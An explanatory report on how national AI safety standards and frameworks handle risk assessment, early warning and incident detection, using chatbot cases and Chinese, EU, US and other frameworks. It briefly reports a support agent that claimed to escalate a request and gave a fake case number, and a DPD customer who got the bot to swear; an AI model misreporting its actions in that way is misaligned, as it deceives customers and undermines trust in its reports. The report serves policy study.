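# AI safety standards: how national frameworks assess risk, give early warning and detect incidents

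## What AI safety standards, risk assessments and early warnings are

AI safety standards are documents in which a recognised body, such as a national standards institute, sets out how organisations should keep AI systems from causing harm. Most ask an organisation to begin with a risk assessment, which works out what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how bad it would be, before anything does go wrong. The organisation then watches the running system for early warnings, which are signals that come early enough to prevent or limit serious harm. If harm happens anyway, the organisation has to detect it, tell whoever needs to know, and fix the fault.

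China, the United States, the European Union and several other countries have published documents of this kind, most of them since 2023. They cover systems ranging from shop chatbots to frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. Many are not legally binding, though some are. Much of their vocabulary comes from older safety fields such as aviation and medicine.

### One chatbot, from assessment to revision

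The provider of an AI system is the company that develops it or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organization that uses it in its own work. For example, an airline that puts a customer-service chatbot on its website is a deployer, and may well have bought the chatbot from a provider. A committee analysis in the California Assembly described such a chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses".

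In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", held Air Canada liable as the company that had deployed the chatbot, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including 651 in damages.

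An airline that wanted to avoid this would start with a risk assessment. A hazard is a possible source of harm that has not yet caused any, in this case a chatbot that can state a refund rule that does not exist. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Suppose the chatbot answers 20,000 refund questions a month and gets one in a thousand wrong. That makes 20 wrong answers, and if each costs a customer about $650, as in Moffatt's case, the expected loss is $13,000 a month. The airline then has to judge whether that is acceptable, and the expected loss alone does not decide this. Bad advice to a passenger with a heart condition might come up only once in several years, and the airline could still reasonably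 refuse to run that risk.

The airline could then add safeguards. It could restrict the chatbot to approved policy pages, have a second AI system check each answer before the customer sees it, or have the chatbot pass difficult cases to a person. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that many vendors now offer the second kind of safeguard. Safeguards can also fail. Mitchell describes a Facebook customer who spent days in April 2026 asking the company's AI support agent for a human. The agent said it was escalating the request and gave a case number. When the customer challenged it, the agent admitted that the number was fake and that no ticket existed.

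Once the chatbot is live, the airline needs something to watch. An indicator is something measurable that tends to change before harm occurs, for instance the share of customers who dispute an answer about refunds. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a set action must follow. The airline might expect 1% of customers to dispute an answer and decide that at 3% in a day, staff take over all refund questions. (Lawmakers also use "threshold" for the size at which a company or model falls under a law.)

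At 20,000 questions a month, the chatbot handles about 670 a day, so the early-warning alarm sounds at around 20 disputes. A software update that garbled every answer would set it off within hours. The steady error of one in a thousand produces less than one wrong answer a day, far too few to set it off. The airline could lower the threshold, but staff would then spend their days on false alarms.

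The next step, detection, is finding out that an incident has happened or is under way. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when an employee spots the wrong refund rule before the customer buys a ticket. Legal definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. In Moffatt's case, the customer detected the incident. On 5 February 2023, almost three months after the conversation, Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Detection by complaint is common even at companies with elaborate monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people,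 rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the cases.

The next step after detection is reporting. At the airline, the employee who reads the complaint tells the team that runs the chatbot, and that team tells the provider if the fault lies in the product. The incident may then be escalated, which means passing it to a higher authority because it meets set criteria. A wrong refund rule usually would not be escalated, since the laws that require companies to notify a government body mostly concern far more serious events, such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure. Small incidents reach public records through the press instead. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers one of the best-known chatbot failures, in which the British parcel company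 DPD's bot swore at a customer in January 2024. The entry's AI-generated explanation classes the event as an incident because it harmed the company's reputation and its customers' trust, which is a broad interpretation of harm.

A small Australian case is more instructive about response and revision than Air Canada's. In July 2026 trade journalists reported that Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper subscription company, had emailed a customer to announce a price rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typing error for 48, but when the customer queried it, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure. According to Mitchell, the company shut the agent down, sent a correction, and found and fixed the cause. It was also still deciding what part AI should play in its customer support.

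That last decision is part of revising the risk assessment, the step that turns the list into a cycle. The incident showed that an agent may agree with a customer's mistaken belief, a hazard that an earlier assessment could easily have missed. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* says that most quality checks test whether the first answer is right, and fewer test what the agent does when the customer pushes back. A revised assessment would include a test of how the agent handles pushback, and probably a higher estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

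### Why testing before release is not enough

All of this has to continue after launch. Sidhu and colleagues give the standard reason, which is that tests before release check for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, while a deployed system meets attacks, uses and behaviour that nobody planned for. At Who Gives A Crap, the trouble began outside the AI system, with a typing error in an email. A tester who gave the agent correct prices and got correct prices back would not have discovered the problem.

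The system can also change after the test. The OECD's entry on DPD attributes its chatbot's swearing to a software update. Customers also contributed. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), a man who could not find his parcel asked the bot to write a poem criticising DPD and then to swear, and it did both. Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, tried to make its assistant Olive more personable, and Olive began to mention its "mother" to shoppers.

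Some of these failures were foreseeable. Anyone testing a public chatbot could think of asking it to swear, and better testing would have spared DPD some embarrassment. The case for monitoring only requires that some failures come as a surprise.

Frontier AI is harder to assess because the numbers that a risk assessment needs may not exist. The airline can count its wrong answers, but nobody has a comparable count for harms that have happened rarely or never. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé distinguish risk, where likelihood and severity can be estimated, from uncertainty, where at least one of them cannot be estimated reliably. They give the example of cyberattacks, where policymakers can know that advanced AI helps with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks will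 follow or how much worse they will be. They add that a model's behaviour in controlled evaluations does not always predict its behaviour in use. They recommend relying less on prediction and more on limiting how far harm can spread, which makes early warning and detection more important.

### What aviation, medicine and nuclear power had already learned

Other industries reached similar conclusions decades ago, often after accidents. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered before the reactor was damaged. Eighteen months later the same valve failure and the same mistake melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose operators had never been taught the lesson of Davis-Besse. A near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident with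 far less harm, but other operators can learn from it only if they hear about it. Aviation concentrated on encouraging people to report problems. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports and which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. US aviation also offers limited immunity from enforcement to those who report voluntarily. In medicine, the United States has a national system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, but Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory. They also warn that past schemes with very broad criteria risked collecting so many unhelpful reports that the useful ones would be hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues find that AI still has no widely adopted system for collecting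 near misses.

### Laws, standards, frameworks and company policies

Four kinds of document could set out what the airline should do about its chatbot, and they differ mainly in what happens if the airline ignores them.

A law binds everyone it covers, and a public authority or a court can enforce it. One example is California's AB 1609, on customer-service chatbots, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) records as enacted on 28 September 2026. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, these businesses must disclose that the customer is talking to a chatbot and let the customer ask for a human agent during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on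 AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027 and the maximum fine as $5,000 per violation. These duties don't cover the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, so an airline could meet all of them even if its chatbot gave customers false refund rules.

A standard sets agreed requirements or guidance in enough detail that an outsider can often check whether an organisation follows them. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, lists what an organisation needs to manage its AI systems responsibly. Following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding, as when an airline requires its chatbot provider to hold a certificate.

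A framework is usually broader and less exact. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the US framework, divides the work into four functions. "Map" means understanding the system's setting and what could go wrong, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means acting on them. "Govern" covers the people, rules and responsibilities behind the other three. The airline's cycle fits easily into these functions, including the instruction to test systems before deployment and regularly in operation. But NIST states that the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may choose the ones that suit it. NIST is now revising this first version.

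A company policy is the airline's own rule, such as the 3% threshold for handing refund questions to staff. It can be the most specific of the four documents, and the airline can usually change it at any time.

### The bodies that write and run the rules

A handful of organisations come up again and again in this field.

- TC260 is the Chinese technical committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI.
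- CNCERT/CC is China's national computer emergency response centre, which collects and circulates warnings about network security.
- CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under the industry ministry that tests AI products and helps to draft standards.
- NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary standards and guidance and has no power to fine anyone.
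- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sits inside NIST and evaluates advanced AI models.
- CEN and CENELEC are two European standards organisations that jointly write the technical standards meant to support the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.
- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under that Act.
- ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations with national bodies as members, publish their AI standards together under the label ISO/IEC.
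- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote a widely used definition of an AI incident and runs the monitor that lists DPD's chatbot.

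## How national bodies write AI safety standards and what force they have

Whether the airline with the refund chatbot has to follow a given standard depends on who issued it and whether any law refers to it. In China, a government regulator usually starts the work, and a committee under its guidance writes the text. The European Union passed its AI law and left the technical detail to private standards organisations. American documents come mostly from a federal agency that cannot enforce them, from industry committees, or from agreements between the White House and a few companies.

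### China

China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, divides national standards into mandatory ones, coded GB, and voluntary ones, coded GB/T, which the state only encourages companies to use. The standards that ministries approve for the industries they oversee are all voluntary. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafts national standards on AI safety. It also issues technical documents in its own name, which have no legal force by themselves.

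A technical document can later become a national standard. TC260 issued a technical document on the basic security of generative AI services in early 2024, and a revised version became GB/T 45654-2025 in 2025. This text has more force than the label "voluntary" suggests. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must assess its security and file the service with the regulator, and regulators have used TC260's requirements to judge those assessments.

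TC260 has also published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, most recently the third, on 14 September 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) that TC260 organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Xinhua names two of the drafters, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology support centre, both of which belong to the regulator. It also mentions research institutes and companies but doesn't name them. Large companies did contribute to the previous version. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found Alibaba and Huawei in that version's acknowledgments.

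The committee revises the framework every year, so it can add what earlier versions left out. The first version barely touched on grading risks, and the second introduced a scheme for doing so, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites the spread of AI agents that carry out tasks and increasingly automated cyberattacks as reasons for the third version.

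The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer liken it to NIST's in this respect. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States, and the record so far supports this. Four months after the first version, TC260 circulated a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risks. The labelling of AI-generated content has moved fastest. TC260 published a draft standard in September 2024, and the final version, GB 45438-2025, became mandatory on 1 September 2025. Labelling is easier to standardise than risk, though, because an inspector can see whether a label is there.

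Industry standards follow a separate path through the ministries. YD/T 7173-2026, for example, sets out what companies need to manage the risks of AI systems. CAICT wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies, according to an article in the business news outlet Yicai (宋, 2026, *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 November. The T in its number marks it as voluntary, but CAICT also tests AI products, so companies that want a good result have a reason to follow it. CAICT plans trials in finance and medicine next.

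### The European Union

The AI Act sets out in general terms what providers of high-risk AI systems must do. These systems include those for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request, supply the technical detail. The Commission described this procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. A provider may comply in another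 way, but it must then make its own case that it meets the law.

The draft European standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), shows how long standards take to write. Its number is prEN 18228, where "pr" marks a draft. The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, and work on this one began on 9 April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, the project page of DIN, the German standards institute. A working group of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, then took two years to prepare a text for enquiry, the stage at which the national standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, collect comments at home.

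The enquiry on the draft European Standard for AI risk management opened on 7 May 2026. The Finnish standards body took comments from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026). In Germany, the comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, on a bilingual edition that costs at least €173.40 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The committee then revises the text and the national bodies vote on it. The draft's catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, gives a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, almost three years after the project began. If the vote succeeds, the standards bodies of all 34 countries must adopt the text unchanged as a national standard. The cover carries a warning not to refer to the draft as a European Standard until then.

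A sister standard on quality management, EN 18286, has already completed these last stages. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) gives 30 October 2025 as the start of the enquiry, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 11 June 2026 as the close of the final vote. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard took just under a year to go from enquiry to legal effect, and at the same pace the risk standard, prEN 18228, would have legal effect in late April 2027. One precedent is weak evidence, and the risk standard could well draw more objections, because it deals with how providers decide which risks to people's rights are acceptable.

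Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the lack of them helped to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duties for standalone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the law firm Garrigues. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, by Danish Standards, which runs the secretariat of JTC 21, explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary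 standards before the requirements took effect.

By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots. It points providers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool for complying with the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the code does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

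### The United States

In a law of January 2021, Congress instructed NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST asked for comments that July, circulated two drafts in 2022 and published the first version in January 2023. More than 240 organisations commented on the drafts. Anyone could take part, but NIST settled the wording itself, without needing a committee's agreement.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, though state lawmakers can give it some force. A Texas AI law passed in 2025, for example, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. A Texas company might therefore adopt the guidance for legal protection.

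A formal American standard for frontier AI is at an early stage. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, accredits other organisations to write standards, including INCITS, a committee for information technology. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice of 16 June, invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join an INCITS project on risks specific to frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The project works by consensus, which under ANSI's rules requires substantial agreement among the affected interests. That is more than a simple majority, but it need not be unanimous.

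Industry has a prominent place in the project. One of the two people quoted in the notice is the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. ANSI also chose him to moderate a July conference session on the project, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI gave no finish date, and the project's number, INCITS 594202x, leaves the last digit of the year open. The finished standard will be voluntary.

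The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, took much less time and involved far fewer parties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president at the time praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

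The accord had no dates at first, but the companies later agreed on them with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

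These "minimum internal standards" are closer to company policies than to standards in the usual sense, because each company commits to having its own and no recognised body has to approve the text. Two companies could meet the January deadline with quite different rules. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before the standards are due, so the auditor may start work without a finished text to check against. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord could still matter, because an auditor who sees a company's records may find problems that no outsider could, but it does not specify what would happen next.

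### Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom

South Korea has gone furthest towards binding rules among these four countries. Its AI Basic Act became law in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, which gave the science ministry a year to write the detailed decree and guidelines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

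Japan relies on voluntary guidance. Its economy and communications ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, after consulting experts and taking public comments early that year. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but imposes no fines.

India's electronics ministry set up a drafting committee in July 2025, led by a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and published voluntary AI governance guidelines that November. Work on them had begun earlier, when another group drafted a report and took public comments on it. The guidelines advise India to rely mainly on its existing laws for now.

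The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but it helps write the European standards because its national body, BSI, remains a member of CEN and CENELEC. BSI issued the draft European standard as *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026) on the day the European enquiry opened. If the standard passes, BSI will have to adopt it. A British company that sells only in the UK could then follow it voluntarily, but would gain no presumption of conformity, since the AI Act would not apply to its product.

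### The dispute over speed and industry influence

Critics of standards committees say that they work too slowly for AI and that large companies dominate them.

Europe provides the clearest evidence that AI standards are slow to write. Forty-one months passed between the Commission's first request and the first harmonised AI standard, and the rest are still unfinished. TC260 published three versions of its framework in that time, but this comparison overstates China's speed, because a non-binding framework is easier to agree on than a text with legal effect. China's mandatory labelling standard, which took a year from public draft to legal force, is a closer comparison.

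The European bodies have tried to speed up. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the CEN-CENELEC technical board decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone new proposals with no direct link to the Commission's AI request. The Commission has also proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for the open-technology think tank OpenForum Europe, lists "limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software" among the current system's problems.

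Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, make consultants disclose their clients, and make the minutes public. Its legal argument rests on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group reasons that if private experts write part of the law, the public should know whom they work for.

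The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity and that it cannot interfere in the technical content, but stressed the controls it does have. Seven of its officials follow the work of JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. Its request also obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small businesses and civil society groups.

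None of this shows who the experts work for. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for their affiliations, Commission staff said they held no documents with that information. Without it, it is hard for outsiders to check how far companies dominate the committee, and for the Commission to rebut the charge that they do. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudsman asked for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). In November her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

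Companies would play a large part in almost any process, since they know most about how their systems work and fail. This becomes harmful when they can weaken a requirement and nobody else involved has the knowledge or time to object. Trade unions and consumer groups rarely have enough staff for years of technical meetings, so a slow process probably favours large companies further. A fast process can exclude other groups altogether, as the White House Accord did.

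Defenders of slow drafting reply that a hasty standard can make bad practice hard to change. Companies build their procedures around a standard and buy certificates for it, and in Europe companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. If the method turns out to be poor, companies remain protected even though it fails their customers. For example, if a committee in 2023 had told companies to test customer-service chatbots by checking the first answer to each question, the AI agent at Who Gives A Crap that went wrong when a customer queried a price might well have passed. Such mistakes are likely because the science of measuring AI safety is, according to Sheehan and Singer, immature in China and elsewhere.

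This reply is stronger when mistakes are easier to correct. TC260 can correct its framework the following September, and because the framework is not binding, a bad paragraph does limited damage in the meantime. A harmonised standard is harder to correct. The European Parliament or a member state can object to one after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its legal effect, but by then dozens of countries will have adopted the text. Caution makes more sense for harmonised standards, at least for rules that prescribe a particular test.

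Caution also leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the AI Act's high-risk protections until December 2027. Under certain conditions, including delay by the standards committee, the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. This could be quicker and would reduce companies' control over the text, but the Commission's officials would have to supply the technical knowledge that the committee's experts provide now.

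## How the frameworks tell organisations to assess risk

The frameworks differ far more in legal force than in the work they call for. Nearly all describe the same procedure, which comes from general risk-management standards such as ISO 31000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and review alongside. The frameworks differ on the risk grade, which is the level they assign to a risk and which determines the safeguards required.

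### The common procedure

Suppose an electricity supplier with 500,000 household customers uses an AI agent to handle billing enquiries. The agent can also schedule remote disconnections for non-payment, and does so about 2,000 times a month. (The supplier and its figures are fictional.) A disconnection is wrongful if the household has paid, or if the law protects it, for instance because someone there uses a home ventilator.

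In the planning stage, the supplier decides what the assessment covers and how much risk it will accept. It might accept at most ten wrongful disconnections a year and at most one case of serious injury or death in 50 years. It should set these limits before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a year building an agent will be tempted to accept whatever risks it finds.

Identification means listing what could go wrong. The agent could misread a payment record, lose track of an agreed instalment plan, or obey a caller impersonating the account holder.

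In the analysis step, the organisation estimates the likelihood and severity of each item. The agent schedules 2,000 disconnections a month, or 24,000 a year. If one in 500 is wrongful, there will be 48 wrongful disconnections a year. If one in 200 of those seriously harms somebody, the supplier should expect 0.24 such cases a year, or about one every four years.

In evaluation, the supplier compares these results with the limits. The agent meets neither, so the supplier has to treat the risk. It could require staff to approve every disconnection. If staff catch nine errors in ten, wrongful disconnections fall to about five a year and serious harm to one case in 42 years, which meets one limit and narrowly misses the other. Phoning each household before the power goes off might halve the remaining risk and bring the agent within both limits. The risk that remains after treatment is called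 the residual risk.

ISO 31000 uses "treatment" broadly enough to include accepting a risk or passing it to someone else. Ziosi and colleagues prefer "mitigation", which they limit to measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Insuring an electricity supplier against power cuts would count as treatment but not mitigation, because it would cover the supplier's losses and still leave households without power.

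The supplier then reviews the assessment whenever the agent, its data or the law changes, and after any incident.

Other documents divide the procedure differently. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), which 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT) published two years before its industry standard, has four stages: governance, identification, assessment and response. *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), from Taiwan's digital ministry (數位發展部), has sector regulators identify, assess and respond to risks when they write rules for their industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division to organise its 65 criteria for scoring twelve AI companies' safety policies.

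### NIST's four functions

NIST's framework divides the procedure among four functions. Under "govern", the supplier would set its risk tolerance. Under "map", it would describe the agent's purpose and setting and record the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact, drawing on similar past uses, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Under "measure", it would start with the most significant risks. It would also write down any risks it will not or cannot measure, a step that could be useful in many assessments.

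Under "manage", the supplier decides whether to go ahead with the agent. It then prioritises the risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources, and makes sure it can switch the agent off.

NIST deliberately leaves the level of acceptable risk to the organisation or its regulators. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the framework and document identical figures, yet reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

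### Article 9 and the draft European standard

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Their providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must estimate those risks for the intended use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and add any that come to light once the system is on the market. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, and consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

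The Act also sets an order for dealing with risks. A provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot remove, and gives deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. A provider therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could have changed the design.

The draft standard prEN 18228, from CEN-CENELEC, provides a method that separates four things an assessor might confuse: the hazard, the risk scenario, the hazardous situation and the harm. In the supplier's case, the hazard could be an agent that acts on out-of-date payment records. In the scenario, a customer pays by bank transfer on Friday, but the agent orders a disconnection on Sunday because the payment doesn't appear in the records until Monday. The hazardous situation is a house without power in which a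 ventilator is running on its battery, and the harm is the injury or death of the person using it when the battery runs out. Each of the four suggests a different safeguard, such as a ban on weekend disconnections or a faster way to restore power.

The draft also covers misuse, which it says can be intentional or unintentional. For example, a customer's former partner who phones and asks the agent to close the account would be misusing it intentionally.

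Providers have to set criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk. The overall criteria guard against the common mistake of judging risks only one at a time. If the supplier's agent had 30 separate hazards, each likely to cause a death once in 300 years, each might look tolerable alone, but together they would cause a death about once a decade.

The criteria have to be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is defensible because the draft covers everything from exam marking to medical software, and no single level would suit them all. However, the public will learn little from a certificate of conformity about how much risk the provider accepted. Acceptable levels are even harder to set for risks to fundamental rights, which the draft covers in a separate annex. A provider can count injuries, but it is unclear what rate of discrimination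 would be acceptable.

### Tiers for the most capable models

The supplier probably did not train the language model inside its agent. If the model is among the most advanced on the EU market, the company that trained it has separate duties under the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Independent experts led the drafting, and the drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

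These companies commit to identifying systemic risks, analysing each one, and deciding whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They must always include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each identified risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, maps out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity.

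The company may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a percentage range for the probability and a euro range for the damage. This makes companies difficult to compare, because outsiders can't tell whether one company's "moderate" means the same as another's 3% chance of a billion euros in damage.

Acceptance then depends mainly on risk tiers, which the company defines itself. Each tier must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, although the company may add other measures, including estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, and the company must describe in advance the safeguards that each tier would require.

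The decision must include a safety margin because testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities, the model may improve after the test, and users may find ways round the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must reduce it to an acceptable level before proceeding, which may mean restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

### South Korea's high-impact systems

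One of the two sets of risk duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to developers of very large models, which the government's decree defines as those trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

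The other concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in areas the Act lists. These areas include energy supply, drinking water, health care, hiring and loan decisions. A business has to check in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it does, the business needs a risk-management plan, a plan for protecting users, human supervision, and records of what it has done. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. The Act has no further grades, so the same basic duties apply to a system that could cause a blackout and one that sifts job applications.

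### Two Chinese grading schemes

CAICT's industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026, is more of a practical toolkit for a company's safety department. According to 宋, it supplies a table of assessment methods, a checklist for identifying risks, and formats for the assessment and response reports. The checklist links each source of risk to a capability the company should have for controlling it. The sources listed under the safety of application services include failing to tell people about a model's abilities and limits, and processing personal information without consent.

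Companies then grade each risk they have identified as severe, high, medium or low, according to its impact. A risk is low if it would cause a small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation. It is severe if it would halt the organisation's key business, leak critical data, seriously damage property or ruin the organisation's reputation.

The standard also calls a risk that the company judges unacceptable a "hidden danger" (隐患), and classes it as major, moderate or general. Chinese workplace safety inspectors use the same term for faults that somebody has to fix. The company may not leave a hidden danger as it is, whereas a grade of "severe" describes what a risk could do. For the supplier, wrongful disconnection might remain a high risk after staff begin to approve every order, but it would stop being a hidden danger once the supplier could justify accepting the remaining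 risk.

TC260's Framework 3.0 grades risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, then matches safeguards to the grade. SESEC reported that the second version, which introduced these dimensions, had five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In the supplier's case, the scenario is an essential service, the agent takes actions rather than only answering questions, and half a million households depend on the supplier.

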